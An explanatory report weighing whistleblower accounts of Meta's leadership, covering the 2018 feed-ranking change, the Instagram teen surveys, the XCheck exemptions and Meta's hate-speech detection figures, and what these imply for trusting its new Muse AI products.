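# Whistleblower accounts of Meta's leadership and what they imply for its AI ambitions

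## Who the witnesses are and why their accounts matter for AI

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2025 it has also been trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded the company, runs it as chief executive and chairman, and controls a majority of its shareholder votes. Since 2021 a series of whistleblowers, insiders who report alleged wrongdoing to authorities, legislators or the public, have accused him and his senior managers of knowing about harms to users, putting growth ahead of fixing them and misleading outsiders. Most of their accounts concern social media, and some describe events more than ten years old. They matter for AI because they bear on whether outsiders can believe what a company under one founder's control says about what its AI does and how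 it will use it, which Meta's own announcements cannot settle.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2021 that outside oversight of the company was like a transport department regulating cars only by watching them drive down the highway (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Kids Online*, hearing record, 2023). She said independent researchers could download and study Google's search results, but only Facebook knew how it chose what each person saw. AI developers are even harder to oversee from outside because they keep their unreleased models and most of their test results private.

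### What Meta is building

Meta's present AI programme grew out of the lukewarm reception in April 2025 of the fourth generation of Llama, its older family of openly released language models. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an interview with Kantrowitz, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), that the company had used up its future ideas on Llama 3, and that Zuckerberg then stopped treating AI as one bet among many and made it "foundational to the entire company". That same April, as Witman recounts in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Zuckerberg rang Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Two days later Wang sent him a memo that recommended a small team of exceptional researchers and a willingness to start from scratch. Meta made a multibillion-dollar investment in Scale, and Wang joined in 2025 to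 lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). The division's stated aim is "personal superintelligence", which in practice means an assistant that knows its user and acts on the user's behalf. Its first model, which Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark*, came out in April 2026. A personal agent called Muse followed in September, and the larger models described in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) followed in October. Meta called these models its most capable and a step towards "bringing personal superintelligence to the billions of people who use our products". Its latest release is Muse Ember, a cheap model for routine agent work, which came out on 9 November and is described in Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

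Witman gives Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 as $130 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Wang recalled that the chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside many times at a gathering in late 2025 to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Nothing in that is improper, and a finance chief should worry about such sums. But the whistleblowers' central complaint is about what Meta sacrifices when a great deal of money depends on growth, and the AI programme has put that kind of pressure on the people who build the models.

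Muse also requires more trust from users than a news feed did. Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) describes how people who connect Muse to their email and bank accounts can have it fill in forms and pay bills. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta has a better chance than almost anybody else of understanding who its users are. *Meta lansează Muse, un asistent AI care face cumpărăturile de Crăciun*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays several assurances Meta gave when Muse reached Britain in late November: the agent asks before it buys anything or sends an email, it has no access to passwords or payment data, and Meta does not share the conversations with advertisers. Users can test the first promise by using the product, but the promises about data can only be checked from inside Meta, and until someone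 independent does so, users have only Meta's word for them.

### From the 2021 disclosures to the end of 2026

The accounts came out over five years, and the later ones overlapped with the rebuilding of Meta's AI work.

- October 2021: Haugen testifies to the Senate subcommittee on the 5th, having given Congress internal documents. Later that month the company renames itself Meta.
- 2023: Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testifies to the Senate. A coalition of states sues Meta over harm to children.
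- March and April 2025: Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, publishes the memoir *Careless People*. Meta obtains an arbitrator's order that stops her promoting it, and she testifies to the Senate on 9 April all the same.
- September 2025: Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former researchers, testify to the Senate about Meta's handling of research on children in virtual reality.
- First eight months of 2026: New Mexico wins a trial against Meta, and a Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in a case about social media addiction, as Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports. New Mexico's court order extends to AI chatbots. In June Wynn-Williams sues Meta over the order that restrains her.
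- August 2026: The coalition's case goes to trial in Oakland, with Béjar as a leading witness. In the second week the parties announce a proposed settlement, which NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts at $17 billion over ten years. Outlook India's figure, up to $18 billion, includes a separate deal with Texas. Meta denies the states' allegations.
- October 2026: *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about Haugen, is in cinemas, and Meta releases Muse Wonder.
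- November 2026: Wang writes on the 22nd that "superintelligence is arriving". Muse launches in Britain as the month ends.

### The five main witnesses

They held very different jobs, and an account is worth most where the job gave its holder a direct view.

| Witness | Post and years at Meta | What they could see at first hand | Documents | Where they spoke | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
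| Frances Haugen | Lead product manager for civic misinformation, later in counter-espionage; 2019–2021 | Her own teams' projects | Tens of thousands of pages, much of it other teams' research | Senate, 2021; press | Memoir; film about her; initiative to help future whistleblowers |
| Arturo Béjar | Engineering director working on safety, 2009–2015; contractor, 2019–2021 | Safety engineering; internal research on teenagers; his own warnings to executives | Internal research and his reports to executives | Senate, 2023; states' trial, 2026 | His daughter's experience on Instagram; key witness for the states |
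| Jason Sattizahn | Researcher, latterly in virtual reality; about six years, to 2024 | User studies and how managers handled them | Yes, through a group disclosure to Congress | Senate, 2025 | Client of Whistleblower Aid, a legal non-profit |
| Cayce Savage | Researcher on young users of virtual reality; about four years, to 2023 | Studies of children in virtual reality | Yes, through the same group disclosure | Senate, 2025 | Client of Whistleblower Aid |
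| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Director of Global Public Policy; 2011–2017 | Top executives' dealings with governments, including China's | Internal messages and meeting notes | Memoir and Senate, 2025; complaints to federal authorities | Author of the memoir; Meta dismissed her; in legal dispute with Meta |

Haugen had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before Meta, so she could compare how several companies dealt with similar problems. But her jobs at Meta were in misinformation and counter-espionage, so what she said about teenagers rests mainly on other people's research, which she took from the company. The documents therefore matter more than her interpretation of them. A public archive now holds 99 exhibits from her disclosures alongside 35 known internal studies of harm to children, according to After Babel's *Thank You, Frances Haugen* (2026), a tribute by writers who have long campaigned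 on the subject. Haugen now also has a public role to protect. WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026) mentions the memoir, the film and an initiative for future whistleblowers. None of these existed when she testified, which limits how much they can explain her testimony.

Béjar has the advantage of having seen the company during two periods. He left in 2015, returned as a contractor four years later, and worked with the internal figures himself. He testified at the Oakland trial that this research showed young users meeting harmful experiences at rates well above those Meta disclosed, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. He has never hidden his personal motive. The Turkish newspaper Takvim's *Instagram’da çocuk güvenliği alarmı! Eski Meta yöneticisi konuştu* reproduces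 an interview in which he said that strangers sent his daughter sexual messages and asked for intimate pictures within weeks of her joining Instagram at 14. That experience may well lead him to read the figures harshly, but they came from Meta's own studies, so a court or a rival expert can examine them without relying on his judgement.

Sattizahn and Savage saw less of the company than the others did, but they saw it more recently. They are the only two of the five who were still at Meta after 2021, so the evidence on whether its practices changed after Haugen spoke out comes from them.

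Of the witnesses, Wynn-Williams worked most closely with Meta's leadership. She arranged Zuckerberg's meetings with world leaders, and senators displayed internal messages and meeting notes while she testified. She also has the most at stake, because she was dismissed, has a book to sell and is in a legal fight. *Transcript*, a record of the hearing (Lima-Strong, 2025), quotes a Meta statement calling the memoir a "mix of out-of-date and previously reported claims" with false accusations added. The charge of being out of date is strong on AI, since Wynn-Williams left in 2017, about six years before the first Llama model existed. When senators asked whether Llama had helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek, she answered that this was widely reported, which adds nothing from her own experience. She did testify that Meta staff briefed Chinese officials on AI while she was there. Asked whether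 that happened once or regularly, she replied that it was "a great area of investigation" for the committee.

None of the five worked in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and all had left before it existed. The same is true of a more recent critic, Kelly Stonelake, whom Meta dismissed in 2024 after 15 years. She warns that the AI boom may amplify the dangers to children already familiar from social media, according to LBC's *Link senior tech executive pay to online safety, says former Meta employee*. Her warning is a forecast by someone who knows the company well. None of these critics can describe firsthand how Wang's division tests a model or decides to release it. Their accounts are relevant to the AI work because Zuckerberg was in charge when they were at Meta and still is.

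### Candour, priorities and correctability

A witness can help to establish Meta's candour (whether it tells outsiders the truth), its priorities (which it chooses when safety and growth conflict) or its correctability (whether anyone can make it change course). Accusations against Meta tend to combine these, but each needs its own evidence. Proof that a company hid one study, for example, does not show that it is also reckless or beyond control. A company might be frank about priorities that most people would reject, or conceal a good deal and still change quickly under pressure.

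Candour is the easiest of these to test, because it only requires comparing a public statement with an internal document. Haugen told the Senate that her documents proved Meta had repeatedly misled the public about its research on children, its part in spreading divisive content and "the efficacy of its artificial intelligence systems". She was referring to the software that looks for rule-breaking posts, which is very different from Muse. But her charge concerns how Meta describes the performance of its own AI to people who cannot measure it, and anyone who now reads a Muse safety report is in a similar position.

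Evidence about priorities is harder to weigh. Haugen said that Meta repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and public safety and "consistently resolved these conflicts in favor of its own profits". She worked there for about two years and saw only some of the decisions, which is limited support for "consistently". Any large company turns down safety proposals, sometimes because they would not work. An account of priorities therefore becomes persuasive when it names a particular proposal, the person who refused it and the reason given at the time. Priorities can also shift with a new product or competitor, so this evidence becomes outdated faster than evidence about who holds power.

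The witnesses say that correcting Meta's course depends on Zuckerberg. Haugen testified in 2021 that he held over 55 percent of the votes and that nobody was holding him accountable but himself. Five years later, Béjar told the Oakland court that only Zuckerberg could have changed a culture that pushed safety aside, and that he had not done so, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Mion's *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg himself has warned that concentrated AI power threatens individuals. He proposes giving everyone a superintelligent assistant, but this would leave him in control of the company that supplies it.

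The August settlement is the best evidence on the other side, since it shows that outsiders can get Meta to agree to change. Meta would limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, admit an independent auditor who can talk directly to the states' attorneys general, and accept a ban on misleading statements about its safety features. Getting that agreement took a lawsuit by dozens of states, a trial, and nearly five years from Haugen's testimony. In a post of 22 November, which Anews quotes, Wang wrote that how humanity acts "over the next year" would have great consequences. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If he is even roughly right about the timing, another correction that took nearly five years would come too late.

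## How research on harm was weighed against growth: the 2021 disclosures

Frances Haugen copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left Meta in May 2021, according to Silicon Republic's *8 SEC complaints filed by Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen*. Many of them were open to staff, and she told the Senate that any employee could read the research on teenagers. She gave the material to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing a series based on it, the Facebook Files, on 13 September. Congress also received copies. She revealed her name on American television on 3 October, two days before her Senate testimony.

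Her lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid also filed eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The SEC protects insiders who report wrongdoing, under a programme that dates from the 2008 financial crisis, and Haugen had come to believe it had the clearest path to reining in Meta, according to The New York Times' *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?* (2021). Because securities law can punish a company for misleading shareholders about harm to teenagers but not for the harm itself, each complaint alleges that Meta misstated or left out something that mattered to investors, as the law and policy site Just Security explains. The subjects ranged from teenage mental health to political division and human trafficking, according to Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*. Two later complaints concerned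 misinformation about covid and climate change, according to The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen’s lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors*. A case against Zuckerberg himself would have to show that he knew Meta had hidden or lied about information that could sway investors.

The best-documented example of her broader charge, that Meta put growth ahead of safety, is a change to how Facebook's news feed ranked posts.

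### The ranking change of 2018

Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between people over material they only watched or read. Staff turned this goal into a score for every post a user might see. Software estimated how likely the user was to like the post, react with an emoji, comment or reshare. It multiplied each likelihood by a number of points, added the results and generally put posts with higher totals nearer the top. A like was originally worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment thirty, according to the Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The score also depended on how closely the people involved were connected.

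To see the effect of those weights, take an invented example in which a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of writing a proper comment on it. The photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. A post attacking a politician might have a 5 percent chance of a like, a 4 percent chance of an angry emoji and a 3 percent chance of a proper comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.15. The attack ranks higher even though the user is less likely to respond to it, because the responses it provokes are worth more points.

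The score counted comments regardless of what they said. Haugen testified that even bullying and hate speech in the comments counted as meaningful, and in an internal document quoted by Gizmodo, staff linked negative comments on a post to greater traffic. One component of the score, called downstream MSI, gave a post credit for the reactions and comments that the software expected it to collect after the user reshared it. A post expected to spread through a long chain of strangers could therefore rank above one that the user would enjoy but not reshare. Haugen said she and Horwitz had read a hundred pages of internal analysis on how downstream MSI spread hate speech, misinformation and violent material.

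People who posted for a living adapted to the new ranking. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, wrote to Meta that its most successful posts on Facebook included some of those it was most ashamed of. Hagey and Horwitz reported that staff of a Polish political party blamed the ranking for their shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative ones. These complaints should be discounted somewhat, since publishers were also losing traffic and parties tend to blame others for their own tone. But according to Haugen, users in Meta's own research also said the change had made the feed less meaningful.

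Staff proposed both hard interventions, which remove posts or accounts, and soft ones, which slow the spread of posts without anyone judging their content. One soft intervention was to make people open a link before resharing it. Haugen thought this was a small imposition, but it would have reduced growth somewhat, because reshares made up 35 percent of what people saw in some countries. Another was to drop downstream MSI from the score.

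Zuckerberg considered a list of these measures in April 2020. Haugen says in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record that he chose not to remove downstream MSI, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any impact on the overall MSI figure. The evidence from the time is a note, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, that a manager named Anna Stepanov sent to colleagues after the meeting. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think it could "go broad", and that Meta would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The note is damaging, and specific enough to count as evidence about priorities, but it is milder than Haugen's summary because it left room for a test and ruled out a launch only if the loss was material.

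Meta did act in part, switching off downstream MSI in 2020 for posts about health and civic matters, though Haugen testified that the software meant to recognise such posts missed 80 to 90 percent of them. The Washington Post article *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes a more successful correction. Meta's data scientists found in 2019 that posts which drew angry emojis were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company cut the value of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

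Haugen told senators that "any time" Meta faced even a tiny loss of growth, such as 0.1 percent of sessions, it chose profit over safety. The emoji decision does not fit so broad a claim, but Meta lost nothing measurable in the end, so the decision does not show what the company would give up. Meta also took about three years to remove a weight that its own analysts had warned about, which counts against the company.

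Haugen's theory, which she developed with Horwitz, was that Zuckerberg protected the MSI score because employees' bonuses depended on it and a fall would have cost many of them money. She told the committee, "this is just our interpretation". A more charitable explanation is that Zuckerberg believed MSI measured whether the feed was good for people, which would have given him a reason to reject changes that lowered it, regardless of bonuses. If so, he was mistaken about the measure, and the staff's analysis had by then given him good grounds to doubt it.

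A second dispute concerns the temporary safeguards that Meta switched on before the 2020 American election. According to *Capitol Riots Breaks the Glass*, an internal document quoted by CNN (2021), Meta rolled them back after the vote and restored them only once the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 had flared up. An official wrote that the company was willing to act "only *after* things had spiraled into a dire state". Haugen said Meta wanted its growth back. Prasad, Murphy and colleagues (2021) reported that Meta told the BBC it had not ended the safeguards but had adjusted them according to signals on its platforms and its contacts with law enforcement. The document is good evidence that Meta loosened its settings too early, but it does not establish that money was the reason.

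### What Meta asked teenagers about Instagram

According to the Wall Street Journal (2021), Meta studied Instagram through focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020, and then in 2021 surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of how long they had used Instagram and what they had seen there. Most of the public argument has been about two slide decks from late 2019. Meta later released both under the name Facebook, with a comment on every slide. The first is an October study of teenagers, and the second is a November study released as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. The size of the November survey comes from the leaked version, which Digital Wellbeing, a site on psychology and technology, reproduced.

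| | October 2019 deck | November 2019 deck |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Teenage Instagram users in the US and UK with a working email address on file; separately, 40 interviewees recruited because they had had bad experiences | 22,410 Instagram users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65 |
| First question | Which of 12 feelings they had had in the past month, including wanting to kill themselves | Whether they had faced each of six difficulties in the past 30 days, drawn at random from 22 |
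| Follow-up | Whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram | For one difficulty they reported, whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact |
| Best-known result | Suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram: 13 percent in the UK, 6 percent in the US | Body image made worse: about one in three teenage girls |
| Whom that result covers | Only those who said at least one of their feelings had started on Instagram | Only girls who had already reported the problem; fewer than 150 answered |

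Public discussion has most often misinterpreted the bottom row. The November deck included a slide for staff with the claim that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The slide omitted that the survey had put the question only to girls who said they had been unhappy with their bodies in the past month. There were 150 of these girls, so one in three is 50 girls across six countries. Meta did not select the 150 at random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points in either direction.

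The October figures shrink even more when all the surveyed teenagers are counted. According to Meta's annotation, 16 respondents, about 1 percent of the total, said they had had suicidal thoughts that they felt started on Instagram. The 13 and 6 percent figures left out everyone who reported no difficulties or whose difficulties had started elsewhere. At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz described them as shares of British and American users and asked Haugen whether that was a fair account of the research. She replied that it accurately described the documents she had read, but it did not. The error made a rare report look like the experience of one in eight British users.

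Haugen's complaint to the SEC cited a different figure, that 13.5 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. The complaint contrasted this with Zuckerberg's answer in Congress in March 2021, when he was asked whether his platforms harmed children and said "I don't believe so". The wording "worse" comes from the November survey, which put its follow-up question only to people who already had such thoughts. According to Meta's notes, fewer than 200 people of all ages answered the follow-up on that subject. If the figure came from there, it represents at most 27 girls and probably far fewer. Meta wrote in its notes on the October deck that even one such person was one too many. Still, the complaint presented the figure as a share of all teenage girls on Instagram, which is a very different claim from the same share of a small group who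 already had such thoughts.

Other findings do not depend on these two surveys. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out results from Meta's research in which 66 percent of teenage girls and 40 percent of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparison, meaning that they felt worse after comparing themselves with others. Of the girls affected, 52 percent blamed images related to beauty. Meta also studied "problematic use", which it counted only when people said both that they could not control their use and that it was materially harming their health or schoolwork. Problematic use peaked among 14-year-olds, 5 to 6 percent of whom met that test. Haugen thought the true share was probably much higher because few children of that age would admit to both, which is a reasonable but unproven assumption.

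Haugen also described a trial with an account that began with an interest in healthy recipes. She said Instagram's recommendations rapidly moved it to extreme dieting and then to posts promoting anorexia. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had got a similar result with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl, although that account started by following others about dieting and eating disorders. Such trials avoid the main weakness of the surveys because they record what the software does instead of asking teenagers to explain their own moods. They show that Instagram could lead a user to dangerous material, but not how many real girls followed that path or how many became ill as a result.

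### Meta's reply and the question of cause

In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), accused the Journal of mischaracterising the work. She mainly argued that for every difficulty on the disputed slide except body image, 11 of the 12, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Meta adds in the annotations that more than half of the teenagers who felt lonely said Instagram helped, as did large proportions of those with thoughts of suicide or self-injury. Across users of all ages, the most common answer for every difficulty was that Instagram had no impact.

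These results belong in any fair account of the surveys, and the early coverage gave them too little room. But Meta treated the positive and negative answers unevenly. In its notes on slide after slide, it warns that the answers are only perceptions from an unrepresentative sample and cannot show cause, which is also true of the answers from lonely teenagers who said Instagram helped them. Meta concedes that the positive answers "should not be over-interpreted", then urges readers not to ignore them, which is sound advice for the negative answers too. Comparing percentages can also hide serious harm, as when a product cheers up many lonely teenagers but pushes a few towards self-injury.

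In its annotations, Meta disputed its own researchers as well as the press. On the November deck's objectives slide, it commented that the research had been designed to understand users' perceptions "contrary to the objectives stated in this slide". It called causal language in the headlines "myopic" and corrected several summaries that did not match their graphs. Some of these criticisms are plainly right, but Meta had let the work circulate internally for two years and criticized it publicly only after the leak. Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity* reports that Meta released the decks after the Journal warned that it was about to publish them itself. The release did not include the larger surveys of 2021, which might have resolved some of the objections.

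Psychologists outside the company largely shared Meta's caution about claiming that Instagram caused harm. Laurence Steinberg, who studies adolescence at Temple University, wrote an essay for the New York Times that October titled *Does Instagram Harm Girls? No One Actually Knows*. Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, told American public radio that most teenagers will say social media harms them if a researcher asks, but that studies comparing their use with measured mental health find little or no connection. Digital Wellbeing also denied, in its commentary on the slides, that they were a "smoking gun".

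The surveys could not establish whether Instagram made teenagers unhappy. Everyone who answered used Instagram, so there was no comparison group of similar teenagers who didn't. Unhappy teenagers may also blame Instagram because they are unhappy. Meta's October survey offers some support for this, since respondents who were dissatisfied with their lives also reported worse effects from other parts of their lives. Testing whether Instagram was the cause would require an experiment in which randomly chosen teenagers stopped using it or saw a different version, and Meta was far better placed than any university to run one.

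Uncertainty about cause does not excuse the company's silence. Meta's researchers had told colleagues that many girls with poor body image felt Instagram made it worse, and had ranked the problem among the priorities for product teams. In August 2021 Blumenthal and Blackburn asked Zuckerberg about teenagers' safety on Instagram, and by Blumenthal's account the company "dodged, ducked, sidetracked". Meta could have disclosed the findings with all the caveats it later published. Zuckerberg may well have been giving his honest opinion when he said "I don't believe so", but he gave Congress no hint that his own staff had collected contrary evidence.

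### Exempting the powerful

Zuckerberg had said that Meta's rules applied equally to everyone. The first article in the Journal's series, *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All. Company Documents Reveal a Secret Elite That's Exempt* (Horwitz, 2021), described a programme called cross-check, or XCheck, which treated politicians, celebrities, journalists and other prominent users differently. It began as quality control. Meta removed an ordinary user's post when software or a moderator found that it broke a rule, but a post by someone on the XCheck list could stay up until better-trained staff had reviewed it, and often they never did. Some accounts were "whitelisted", which exempted them from enforcement altogether.

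By 2020 the list held at least 5.8 million users. In one example reported by the Journal, the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, which he denied. Moderators could not immediately delete the pictures because of his status, and tens of millions of people saw them before they were removed. A confidential internal review in 2019 had called the favouritism widespread and "not publicly defensible", and said that Meta was not doing what it publicly claimed to do.

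A system like this is defensible, because mistakenly deleting a president's post or a newspaper's report does more damage than mistakenly deleting a holiday photo. Meta's spokesman said the purpose was to give such posts a second check, accepted that criticism of how Meta had carried this out was fair, and said the company was working to end whitelisting. That defence justifies a second review before removal, but not permanent immunity or a review queue that nobody reads.

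Meta's answer to its Oversight Board is harder to defend. Meta created and funds the Board, a panel of outside experts, to review its decisions on individual posts. When the Board examined the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked how the rules for prominent users worked. Meta answered in June that cross-check applied to only "a small number of decisions". After the Journal's article, the Board concluded that Meta had not been fully forthcoming, and Meta admitted that its phrase could have given a misleading impression. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her prepared text for the Senate, called the Board "as blind as the public". The documents support her on cross-check, since the Board learned the size of the programme from a newspaper.

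### Places that got less attention

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Meta until it dismissed her in September 2020, had reached a similar view of the company's priorities before Haugen spoke. She set it out in a farewell memo, which BuzzFeed News reported that month, and in more detail to the Guardian in April 2021. Zhang had found governments using networks of fake accounts and pages to manufacture support or harass opponents. In Honduras, staff who ran the president's official page also controlled hundreds of pages made to look like ordinary people. Meta took nearly a year to remove that network after she reported it, and more than a year to act on a similar operation by Azerbaijan's ruling party. She said managers acted faster when a case involved the United States, Western Europe or bad press than when it involved other countries. She did not see this as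 a plot, and described many of Meta's decisions as "slapdash and haphazard accidents". Meta rejected her account of its priorities and said it had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts. Her evidence is valuable because she did this work herself and did not rely on Haugen's documents.

Haugen's most direct testimony, about her own work, fits with Zhang's. Her last team, in counter-espionage, could handle only about a third of the cases it knew of at any time. Its members knew that even a basic detector would turn up many more, so understaffing gave them, as she put it, "an implicit discouragement from having better detection systems". Her account suggests how a company could remain ignorant of a harm without anyone ordering a cover-up, since a team that already has too many cases has little reason to look for more.

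Meta appeared to spend more on protecting users who brought in more revenue. Haugen told the Senate that, as she recalled, 87 percent of spending against misinformation went on English, although only about 9 percent of users spoke it. She also said that Meta's safety systems covered two of the six languages she counted in Ethiopia, where ethnic violence was under way. These statements, like her claims about how little rule-breaking material Meta's software caught, rest on documents from other teams. They support Zhang's complaint about neglected countries, but a language's share of spending is a crude measure of neglect because some tools can serve several languages.

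### Malice or incentives

Meta attacked Haugen's standing within hours of her testimony. It told the BBC that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a "decision-point meeting" with senior executives. It also pointed out that she had told senators at least six times that she did not work on the subject they were asking about. These points are relevant, and they mean she knew of the April 2020 meeting only from notes. But they do not discredit the notes or the research, whose authenticity Meta did not dispute when it annotated the decks.

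Meta also cited the $13 billion it had spent on safety since 2016 and the 40,000 people it employed on safety and security. Those are large commitments, but they don't show what Meta did when a safety measure conflicted with a growth target. A company can pay thousands of people to remove harmful posts and still refuse to change the ranking that spreads them. According to Haugen, Meta's growth teams worked apart from its safety teams, and new growth projects regularly undid the safety teams' work.

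Zuckerberg answered in a note to employees, which he made public on the evening of the hearing. He called the idea that Meta put profit above safety "just not true". He argued that the 2018 ranking change had shown people fewer viral videos and more content from friends, even though Meta knew people would spend less time on Facebook. He found it illogical that Meta would deliberately promote angry posts for profit, since advertisers did not want to appear beside them. He also asked why a company that wished to ignore research would have built a large research programme.

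These points work best against the accusation that Meta intended harm, which Haugen mostly did not make. She told the Senate that she did not think Meta had ever "set out to make a destructive platform". When Senator Rick Scott asked whether the company had tried to reduce the harm to teenagers, she answered that, given its incentives, "they did the best they could". Asked why Meta had dissolved her old team, she said she could not know other people's motives. In her December testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), she allowed that Meta might not have caused all the problems she listed, but insisted that it had made them worse and had incentives to leave things as they were.

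Zuckerberg's reply does not answer that narrower charge. He may have been sincere about the purpose of the 2018 change, but his intentions in January 2018 do not explain why he protected the score in April 2020, after staff had shown him its effects. Advertisers' distaste for angry posts also gives Meta a real incentive to fix the ranking, but evidently one too weak to make it do so promptly.

Haugen did not always state her case carefully. In her opening statement she accused Meta of "buying its profits with our safety", which sounds like a deliberate bargain. The documents support a less dramatic account, in which staff identified harms and proposed remedies, and on at least one important occasion Zuckerberg declined a broad remedy because of its effect on a growth measure. Meta's statements to Congress and its Oversight Board also left out things its own employees had written down. Haugen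 inferred that Meta "consistently" chose profit, that bonuses explain the April 2020 decision, and that Instagram causes mental illness in a significant share of teenagers. The first and third inferences go well beyond what her documents can prove.

Although Haugen explained Meta's conduct by its incentives, she still held Zuckerberg responsible. She said Meta had few layers of management and used metrics to settle disputes that managers settle elsewhere. As a result, she said, thousands of employees each worked to raise the same numbers, and nobody was responsible for the total effect. She told Blumenthal that "the metrics make the decision", but that this was itself a decision, for which the chief executive had to answer. The April 2020 note supports her on that point, because Zuckerberg himself chose to keep MSI as the test of what Meta could launch.

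## How Meta's public safety figures were built

Haugen complained that Meta let metrics dictate its internal decisions, and Meta also used them to persuade outsiders that it was controlling harmful posts. In 2021 it told the public that its software found about 97 percent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Some of its own staff estimated that year that the software was removing posts that accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech views. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of the hate speech Meta removed and the second is a share of the hate speech people saw. An AI developer could also truthfully announce that software caught 97 percent of the dangerous requests its model refused, without disclosing how many the model answered.

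### A high rate that leaves most posts up

Meta calls its public figure the proactive rate. It is the share of the rule-breaking content Meta acted on that the company found and flagged before a user reported it. Acting on content usually means removing it, but sometimes means covering it with a warning or disabling an account. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes the rate as an indicator of "how effectively we detected violations". But the calculation excludes content that nobody found, so the rate cannot show how much Meta missed. Measuring that requires the removal rate, the share of all rule-breaking content that Meta removes.

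Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a month. Meta removes 400, and the other 9,600 stay up. Meta's software found 388 of the removed posts before anybody complained. The proactive rate is 388 ÷ 400 = 97 percent, and the removal rate is 400 ÷ 10,000 = 4 percent.

The proactive rate can also rise whether Meta removes more hateful posts or fewer. If the software improves until it finds 776 posts, and users still report the other 12, Meta removes nearly twice as many posts as before and the rate becomes 776 ÷ 788, or 98.5 percent. If the software stays the same but Meta makes reporting so tedious that users flag only 6 posts, Meta removes slightly fewer posts than before, but the rate is 388 ÷ 394, which is also 98.5 percent.

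In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), Meta's vice-president of integrity, wrote that the share of removed hate speech that Meta's systems found before users reported it had climbed from 23.6 percent, when Meta began publishing the figure, to over 97 percent. Haugen's disclosures contained far lower internal estimates of a different measure, the share of all hate speech that Meta acted on. The Wall Street Journal reported these estimates in an article that Fox Business excerpted in *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, and Daily Maverick compared similar estimates with Meta's and Zuckerberg's public statements.

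| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | A senior engineer, in an internal note | 2% | Share of hate speech views that came from posts the software removed |
| January–March 2021 | Meta, in public | 96.7% | Of the hate speech Meta acted on, the share its software detected |
| March 2021 | Zuckerberg, to Congress | Over 95% | Of the hate speech Meta takes down, the share "done by an AI and not by a person" |
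| March 2021 | A team of employees, internally | 3–5% | Share of hate speech views that came from posts the software removed |

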